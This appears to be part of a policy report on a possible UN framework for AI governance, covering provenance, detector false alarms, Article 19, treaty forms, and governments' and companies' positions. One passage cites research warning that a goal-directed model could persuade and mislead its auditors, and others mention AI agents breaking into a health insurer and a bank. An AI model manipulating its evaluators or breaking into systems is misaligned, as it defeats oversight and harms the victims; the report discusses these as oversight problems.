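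A valid record does not prove that a picture shows what it appears to show either. A reporter could stage the scene or photograph a fake image on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that wasn't authentic.

Provenance records are therefore more useful for defending genuine material than for exposing fakes. If the Bolivian water company had signed its real announcements, journalists could have checked them. The fake recording's lack of a provenance record would have proved little, because most genuine recordings don't have one.

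### What a detector would catch

Platforms could instead use software to look for synthetic content. In a hypothetical set of one million posts, 1% are synthetic. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Synthetic | Not synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

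Although the detector sounds 95% accurate, only 16% of the posts it flags are synthetic. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove about five ordinary posts for each synthetic one. Checking them all by hand in a day, at two minutes each, would take 246 reviewers.

Catching more synthetic posts would hardly make the detector's flags more reliable. If it caught every synthetic post but still flagged 5% of the others, 17% of its flags would be right. If it caught 95% of synthetic posts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, 91% of its flags would be right. Buyers of detectors should therefore ask about the false alarm rate first.

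Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would not be enough for a platform to decide which posts to remove, because a health ministry might use AI to translate a vaccination notice into Aymara, and people can write lies without AI.

### The censorship objection

Governments that want to silence critics often accuse them of spreading falsehoods. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "false information" about its armed forces. It has since jailed people for talking about civilian deaths in Ukraine. In Singapore, a minister can order someone to publish a correction, and the person can appeal to a court only afterwards. A Philippine court convicted Ressa herself of cyber libel in 2020 over an article on her news site.

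Opponents of information integrity rules expect more of this because a government, or a company that is afraid of one, will usually decide what is false. Officials make mistakes, and they have a stake in the decision when the story is about them. A company that can be fined for leaving up false posts, but not for deleting true ones, will delete many true ones. A UN agreement adds another danger, because governments that jail journalists would help write it and could later cite it in their defence. The UN's definition of information integrity includes the freedom to speak, but a government could easily leave that part out when quoting it.

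I think this objection is right about any rule that requires officials to judge the truth of what people say. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a platform to disclose who paid for an advertisement. The Panel wants governments to focus more on the design of platforms and less on individual posts, which would avoid some of the problem. But an order to show users less "polarising" material would still require someone to decide which opinions are polarising.

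### Which rules pass Article 19

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, has a test for this. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference, with no exceptions. It also protects the right to seek, receive and share information across borders, which a government may restrict only on three conditions:

- **Law:** a law sets out the restriction, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids and to stop officials from applying it as they please.
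- **Aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity:** the restriction is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so a government cannot use a ban where something milder would work.

Neither truth nor information integrity is on the list of aims. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has said that governments may not impose general bans on mistaken opinions. A government would have to connect each rule to a more specific aim, such as protecting the right to vote under Article 25. Courts have not ruled on most of the measures below, so the results are estimates.

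| Measure | Possible aim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional provenance records | None needed, as nobody has to use them | Pass |
| Compulsory records that name the author | Public order | Fail, because they would expose anonymous critics |
| Labels on realistic fakes of real people | Others' rights and reputations | Pass, with exceptions for satire and art |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent | Others' rights and reputations | Pass |
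| Ban on deliberately giving voters a false election date | Others' right to vote | Pass, if it is narrow |
| Access to platform data for researchers | Others' right to vote, or public health | Pass, with protection for users' privacy |
| Duty on platforms to remove "disinformation" | Unclear | Fail, because it is too vague |
| Automatic removal of posts that a detector flags | Others' rights | Fail, since 84% of the posts in the example were not synthetic |

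A declaration could include a lot without giving governments new powers to censor. It would be safest to leave out any general duty to remove false content, though some governments will ask for one.

The test has limited force in practice. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Russia has ratified it but still passed its 2022 law.

### How bad information weakens oversight of AI

Governments need reliable information to regulate AI, and some people have reasons to interfere with it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that covertly opposed new data centres in the American debate about them. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in this story. Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, and a campaign like this makes it easier for companies to dismiss them as dupes of a foreign power.

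False reports can also bury real ones. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because they were getting so many worthless reports written with AI. An incident reporting system for AI would face the same problem. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in could have sat unread for much longer if it had arrived among thousands of plausible fakes.

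AI could also mislead the people who check it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own could use persuasion to influence its auditors. In their experiments, the AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed, which suggests a partial remedy. An evaluator who questions a model about its safety could impose similar limits and check its claims against the logs before reading more of its arguments.

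The technology behind provenance records would help with forged reports. AI companies could sign their incident reports, and evaluators could sign their test results. If each government kept a list of the companies' public keys, its software could move a signed warning to the top of the inbox. This would not restrict anyone's speech, and the public could still send unsigned tips.

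## Legal forms: resolution, framework convention or new agency

Guterres has not said what legal form his framework should take. The six elements that allAfrica lists would fit in either a two-page resolution or a long treaty with its own inspectors. Governments could agree on a resolution much sooner than on a treaty, but they could also ignore it with far fewer consequences.

| Form | Who must agree | How fast a precedent moved | What it binds | After a breach |
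|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | 11 months from the promise of the Panel and the Global Dialogue to their creation | The UN's own staff and budget | Criticism |
| Political declaration with annexes | In practice, nearly every government | Three years from the proposal for the Global Digital Compact to its adoption | Nobody, legally | Awkward questions at a review meeting |
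| Framework convention with protocols | Each state that joins, and enough of them to bring it into force | Climate convention: just over three years from the start of talks to legal force, and almost 11 more for its first protocol | States that join, with most of the detail in protocols that they join separately | Reports, a compliance committee, sometimes trade restrictions |
| Agency with inspectors | Each state that joins, including those with the most to inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): under four years from proposal to founding, and about 15 more to inspections covering all of a country's nuclear material | States that accept inspection | A report to the Security Council |

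### Resolutions and declarations

A government submits a draft resolution, diplomats negotiate the wording, and the General Assembly votes on it or adopts it without a vote. If the resolution costs money, the Assembly's budget committee also reviews it. The resolution takes effect at once, but only inside the UN. For example, it could require the UN secretariat to keep a list of national offices that receive incident reports, but it could not require OpenAI to send those offices any reports.

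*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes starting with a resolution. A UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built around the UN's existing technology office, would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some oversight authority. States would take on binding obligations later, through conventions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from several foreign universities. The paper is dated November 2025, and a research archive posted it in November 2026.

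The paper's emergency measures include halting a model's deployment and freezing financial flows. The General Assembly cannot order either, so the platform would lack its strongest powers until states agreed on a convention.

Some resolutions have led to treaties quickly. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in December 1963, and most of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties based on it did not come into force until 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted rules for space but disagreed about which human rights mattered most. An AI resolution would probably need similar agreement between the United States and China to become law within a few years.

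A political declaration is longer and takes more bargaining. The Assembly authorises talks, and two ambassadors usually lead them and circulate drafts. Near the end they often put the text "under silence", which means it stands unless a government objects before a deadline. Leaders then adopt it at a summit.

The roadmap by Camelli and de Mooij is closest to this form. It would be a single framework with six annexes, covering:

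- tests for frontier models
- information integrity
- access to compute and data
- governments' own use of AI
- compatibility between national rules
- options for new UN institutions.

Governments would prepare it across the first two sessions of the Global Dialogue. The first has passed and the second is due in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that the Dialogue has a "non-negotiating" format and no new money from the UN's regular budget. Their timetable therefore looks unrealistic unless the General Assembly changes the mandate early in 2027.

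Governments sometimes reject even non-binding texts. The United States left the talks on the UN's migration compact in 2017, and five countries voted against the finished text in 2018. Still, *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, and that states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

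### A framework convention with protocols

A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general duties and creates a decision-making body, leaving detailed rules to later treaties called protocols. The Assembly sets up a negotiating committee, the committee agrees on a text, and governments sign it. Signing normally only signals support. Ratifying binds a government, and most governments need their parliament's approval to do it. The convention comes into force once enough states have ratified it. Each protocol goes through much the same process.

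Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed such a treaty for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their possible protocols include ones on access to AI, sharing its benefits, concentration, manipulation and military use. They would begin with public safety, and sort AI systems into four tiers:

1. Low-risk systems would need no internationally coordinated regulation.
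2. Higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards.
3. Developers could build and run very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory.
4. Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

A political council would take the main decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to monitor compliance and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. A core group of states could save time by starting without the rest, but the third tier would have little effect if the United States or China stayed outside, because their companies could keep building very high-risk systems at home.

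An expert panel convened by former presidents of the General Assembly made a similar proposal in May 2025, calling for a UN convention on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The convention would have risk tiers, licences and red lines, and would share the benefits of AGI. The panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio, also wanted a special session of the General Assembly and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. Experts disagree about what counts as AGI, so a company could deny that the treaty covered its model. The CIGI tiers depend instead on risk, which evaluators can at least partly test.

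The ozone treaties are the best precedent for speed. Governments adopted a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. The protocol came into force 16 months later. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Its members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all of them without a new ratification. An AI protocol would need a similar procedure to keep a compute threshold up to date.

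But a few companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, and they could earn money from substitutes. AI development is similarly concentrated, but a company that has to abandon a frontier model has no substitute to sell.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

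The treaty's scope has several gaps. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

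The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Medicare break-in might fall within that exception because it involved a public health insurer. It would be harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in does.

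The treaty's duties are broad. States must ensure adequate oversight and transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. They must protect people's access to public debate, offer remedies for human rights violations, and consider whether to ban certain uses of AI. Each state must appoint an independent body to check compliance and report to the other members within two years of joining. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no international inspectors or fines, and a member can leave on little more than three months' notice.

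The treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needed four ratifications, at least three from members. If the last of these arrived on 15 January 2027, the treaty would come into force on 1 May.

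The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is open for signature only to the Council's members, the EU and the other states that helped to write it. Any other state, including Barbados and China, must wait for the convention to come into force and then for an invitation, which any existing party can block. The convention could give UN negotiators useful wording, but it would be hard to turn into a treaty for 193 countries.

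### An IAEA for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores four institutions that rely on control over compute. National regulators would examine large training runs before they started. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards for these regulators, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries certified by the agency to import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

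The agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, so its early steps would not need a treaty. The chip agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, but it would offer access to chips instead. Belfield accepts that all this might take decades, as the nuclear system did.

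Nuclear inspections work mainly because bombs need rare materials that inspectors can measure. AI depends on chips in a similar way. Belfield points out that each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but a compute threshold goes out of date much sooner. Trained models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. Belfield himself writes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions.

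The nuclear system also lets the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT decide whether to accept inspections and at which sites. A similar exception for the United States and China would make an AI version ineffective, because it would leave out most frontier developers.

Inspectors can also miss violations. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq, which they had been inspecting for years, had a secret nuclear weapons programme. When they find a breach, they depend on the Security Council to act. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

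Belfield's plan also conflicts with the World Internet Conference paper. His chip agreement builds on American export controls, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat such controls as an obstacle to cooperation. China would be unlikely to join an agency that could certify it as unfit to buy chips, unless the same rule applied to the United States.

### What made ICAO and the IPCC work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but countries have reason to meet its standards because their airlines want to land in other countries. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another's safety certificates if they meet the minimum standards, and may refuse those that do not. In 2021 the United States found that Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards and barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes until 2023.

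AI companies want foreign customers too. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market, allAfrica reported. This could work for a closed model sold to hospitals in Europe, but not nearly as well for an open-weight model or an unreleased internal one.

ICAO's method of updating its rules would transfer more easily. Its technical standards are in annexes, which its 36-member council can change by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect unless a majority of member states objects, but a country that cannot comply may opt out if it tells the others. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect only after every party accepts it. AI testing standards will need frequent changes, so they belong in annexes like ICAO's.

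The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had plenty of public research to assess, and governments approved its summaries, which made it hard for them to disown the findings later. The UN's AI panel has neither advantage. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* add that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

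More time would help the Panel only if companies also released more data. Even then, scientific agreement might not lead to action. Governments have accepted the IPCC's main findings for decades, and the climate talks in Antalya still collapsed.

### What each proposal covers

The proposals differ in how they treat the three concerns behind the Bridgetown call.

| Proposal | Oversight | Concentration | Information | Main omission |
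|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelli and de Mooij | Common tests, and human oversight of governments' AI | Shared compute, data sets and a voluntary fund | A declaration on authenticity, elections and platforms | None of the three, but it shares access to AI more than control |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Licences, a joint laboratory and bans | A possible later protocol | A possible later protocol on manipulation | Details on concentration and information |
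| Belfield | Approval of training runs, tests and inspections | Shared benefits, but a joint project that concentrates frontier training | Nothing | Information |
| UN convention on AGI | Risk tiers, licences and red lines | Shared benefits | Nothing specific | Information |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Monitoring of frontier models and emergency halts | Coordinated management of chips, compute and data | Shared databases to trace AI-generated content | None of the three, but many mechanisms are only a line or two long |

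The proposals with the strongest oversight offer the least on the information environment, which is unsurprising because a body that can count chips has no particular skill in protecting elections. Carelessly combining oversight with work on the information environment is dangerous. For example, the tracing databases that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest could help to expose anonymous critics as well as forgeries.

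### One instrument or several

The main argument for a single instrument is that countries could trade concessions. The United States and China might accept outside tests of their models if other countries accepted limits on chips. Poorer countries might accept reporting duties in return for compute and money. If each subject had its own treaty, rich countries could sign the one on safety and ignore the fund. A single instrument would also be easier for small countries, which cannot send diplomats to three sets of talks at once.

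Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts in one agreement with annexes. The record is less encouraging. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits derived from them. No country could sign the agreement until that annex was ready.

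A package treaty can also lose an important country over one chapter. Negotiators spent nine years on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covered subjects from fishing to shipping lanes. President Reagan refused to sign it because its rules on deep-sea mining would have shared technology and profits with poorer countries. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994, but the United States has still not joined. An AI treaty that included compulsory sharing of compute could easily lose an important country in the same way.

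Separate instruments would let states negotiate each subject at its own pace. Rules on chips need the agreement of a few producing countries, while a duty to notify victims is useful in almost every country. Rules on information risk censorship, and a dispute over them should not delay a common format for incident reports.

The most encouraging precedent is a very narrow treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident publicly until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it came into force in October, six months after the explosion. Only three states had to join for it to take effect. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite it as a model for reporting on frontier AI.

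A similar AI convention could require each state to make its companies keep logs and report break-ins within days, and to pass the warning to the victim's government. This would address the clearest gap in the hacked bank case without having to define AGI or count anyone's chips. However, the nuclear treaty followed a disaster that frightened most of Europe, and the AI incidents so far have been much less serious. The duty would also fall on governments, which can pass on only what companies tell them.

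Several instruments therefore look more promising than one, provided that poorer countries don't lose their leverage. The Montreal Protocol suggests how to protect that leverage. In 1990 its members agreed on a fund to help developing countries meet the protocol's limits, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. A notification convention could likewise pay for a response team in each poor country that joined. That would be far cheaper than the full Global Fund for AI, and donors could see what they were paying for. Information integrity could stay in a non-binding declaration, and rules on chips could wait until the United States and China were ready to discuss them.

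### The calendar for 2027

Guterres's year ends in November 2027. Judging by the precedents, this is enough time for a resolution and perhaps a short declaration, but probably not for a framework convention or an agency.

After the second Global Dialogue in May, its co-chairs are due to consult governments on shared priorities. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for the session that opens in September 2027. The review should cover the Panel and the Global Dialogue, since both came out of the Compact. Governments could use the review to let the Global Dialogue negotiate texts, or to let the Panel request data from companies through the companies' home governments. The session runs until September 2028, so the Assembly may not decide until well after Guterres's deadline.

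## Who would take part: governments, companies and the critics of a UN role

The United States, which hosts most of the frontier AI developers, has already refused to take part. President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Few other governments went that far. In that debate, 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI, more than mentioned climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

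### Two votes in the General Assembly

Votes are a better guide to governments' positions than speeches, and two this year are useful. In February the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Panel by 117 votes to 2, after the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists only Paraguay as joining the United States in voting against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who he said managed a large state-owned bank.

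America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel alongside Russia and China, as The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* noted, but the Panel is only a group of experts who write reports.

The second vote was much closer. Two days after the Bridgetown summit, the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. The European Union, Canada, Japan and Norway joined the United States in opposing it, although Norway had helped lead the call for control of frontier AI.

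The split over who should make international AI rules seems less deep than Jordan Mills (2026) suggested in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate review of UN digital policy before talks on it had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Many Western governments will apparently support a UN process but not one that Russia drafts, so the choice of sponsor for Guterres's framework may matter as much as the wording. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, a more practical problem that would be cheap to fix.

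### What governments want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has repeated the American objection to global governance of AI for more than a year. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He rejected global governance again in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He told the Council this September that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure.

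The US administration instead wants to export complete packages of American AI technology that partners can use to build what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty". The June export controls showed that this sovereignty could end quickly.

The refusal leaves some room for cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and said officials were still talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). Washington might accept an agreement to report break-ins if its supporters presented it as a security measure and left out the words "global governance".

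China's official position is almost the opposite. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same 2025 meeting that China supported a central role for the UN, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, describe this as part of an ambition to build alternative institutions. The two policies are compatible, since China can expect many developing countries to be sympathetic in both the UN and the new organization. Neither policy commits China to letting outsiders test Chinese models.

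Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls and international talks to be held only among governments and by consensus, 谭 reported in September. A year earlier, its delegate had questioned whether AI belonged in the Security Council, partly because he thought Western states were over-represented there.

France has probably gone furthest among the Western powers in supporting a UN role. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Macron also wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, plans to seek a single set of global safety standards there (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). The EU's delegates mostly stress the Panel's independence, but the EU also has its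 own binding AI law, which gives its position more weight than statements alone would.

India has put wider access to AI ahead of new restrictions. It concluded in its national guidelines of November 2025 that it did not yet need a separate AI law.

African governments have asked for both access and rules. In 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister cited the African Union's common position and called on the UN to lead in building a fairer system. His Algerian counterpart said that Africa had 18% of the world's people and 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. Mottley made a similar complaint at the Bridgetown summit. According to allAfrica, she said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. These countries would gain the most from a framework, but they have little to offer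 the United States or China in exchange for joining.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are talking outside the UN. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with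 AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks ("US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026).

Bessent's version is hard to treat as a commitment until one of the governments writes it down. There is a precedent from November 2024, when both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The phrase "human control" also lacks a definition, and the weapons talks spent years on it.

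The incident channel is the most useful part because it gives officials something to do. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American bank, the two governments could talk within hours, though countries such as Barbados would not be included. As with any hotline, the two governments could also use the channel to send each other misleading accounts.

A deal between two countries can still grow into a wider one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and more than 100 countries later joined it. Supporters of a UN framework should probably want the US–China talks to succeed, even though those talks bypass the UN.

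### The companies ask for rules

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker.

Amodei and Altman took this message to the Security Council on 23 September. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems could be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua). Both said their companies would slow releases if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models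 in the week since their first calls for pacing.

The promise is weak because each company decides for itself when a threat exists, so the releases did not break it. An outsider could hold a company to a commitment that named a test, a result and a consequence, but not to a promise to slow down "as much as necessary". Altman's later proposal for limits based on perplexity is more specific, but it depends on the other companies agreeing.

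Companies have a good reason to involve governments in a slowdown. Competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking competition law, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers. Self-interest may also play a part, since a leading company loses less than its rivals if everybody slows down together.

Other companies have been less enthusiastic. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers should do safety work in the open. Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models, so slower training would cost it money. A month later Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a middle position in Bridgetown, saying that AI was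 in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up.

The companies that want international rules have done little to help the UN write them. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, told Stokel-Walker that the companies had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways". But people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the more than 40 founding members of a commission on AI that the International Telecommunication Union set up in July.

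### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

Supporters of a UN role often say that 118 countries, about 61% of the UN's members, have no part in the main talks on AI. The UN's High-level Advisory Body produced the figure in 2024 by checking who had joined seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
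- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies
- the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

The choice of initiatives affects the result. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, but no country outside the G7 could have done so. The count also leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Several of the seven initiatives were one-off declarations, so a country that missed them did not necessarily lose much influence. If a new count included China's organisation and the Finnish–Norwegian call, probably fewer than seven countries would belong to every initiative.

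Guterres said 111 countries were new to AI discussions, which would be about two-thirds of the 163 delegations at the first Global Dialogue. This cannot be literally true, because every UN member joined the consensus on the AI resolution of March 2024. He probably meant that these countries had not taken part in AI talks outside the UN.

Despite these caveats, it is still true that most countries, especially poor ones, have taken little part in the meetings where the large AI powers discuss safety.

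### The case against a UN role

The most common objection is that the UN is too slow. The Stimson Center says that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The General Assembly took 11 months to turn its promise of a Panel into a resolution. In that time, the length of the tasks that agents can complete would have grown about fivefold at the faster of METR's two rates, a doubling every 4.6 months. National governments are not always faster, as the EU's postponement of its own rules shows. But they can act quickly in an emergency, which the UN usually cannot.

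Enforcement is a bigger problem. Either the United States or China could veto a binding rule in the Security Council, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI development.

The UN's defenders have not really answered this. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the UN as a leading force in AI governance, but their evidence on civilian AI consists mostly of recommendations, reports and new forums. (Their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel to the UN.) This record shows that governments can agree on texts at the UN, but it provides little evidence of whether a company has ever changed how it trains a model because of one.

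Critics also fear that authoritarian governments would shape the rules. The November vote supports this concern, because a Russian text passed over the objections of most rich democracies. The risk depends on the subject. A government that jails journalists could use a UN text on disinformation to justify doing so, but it would find little justification in a duty to report that an AI agent has broken into a bank. Those reports would need to leave out technical details that could help an attacker.

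American officials argue that international rules would hold back innovation. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny. The Lexington Institute's American commentary *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate US policy.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about enforcement, since a body without enforcement powers cannot stop a training run. A critic could reply that non-binding texts sometimes become treaties, as the declaration on outer space did, but the United States would still have to ratify the treaty. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which shows that it will restrain its own companies when it sees a reason to.

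### What only the UN can offer

The best argument for the UN is the practical one that a warning system works better the more countries belong to it, because an AI agent can break into a computer in any country. The G7 could set up an excellent warning system and still have no one to contact in a country outside the group, such as Barbados.

Legitimacy is harder to measure, but it also has practical effects. A government is more likely to open its data centres to inspectors, or to trust another country's test results, if it helped write the rules. Small states also get more from a forum where they can vote than from one where they can only make requests.

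Neither argument requires the UN to license models or set technical thresholds. Both support a fairly modest role, and the American objections apply least to that role.

### Smaller groups

Governments that find the UN too slow have several alternatives.

| Group | Who is inside | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, including the United States and Japan, with the EU taking part | Nothing itself, but members control much of the chip supply chain |
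| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, including the United States, China and India | Nothing, and it works by consensus |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | Nothing yet, though Macron wants to make its principles a condition of market access |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | 32 states and the European Commission, up from 22 countries in September | Nothing |
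| European Union | 27 countries | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments that host most frontier developers | Each can control its own companies but cannot check the other's |

The smaller groups are not much better at enforcement than the UN, except for the EU, which has a court and a large market, and the two governments that host the developers. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and companies can report through the OECD on how they follow it, but both the code and the reporting are voluntary.

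The G20 looks like the most promising of the larger groups because it includes both the United States and China and is small enough for serious bargaining. But either country could block an agreement, and most of the 118 countries are represented only indirectly, if at all.

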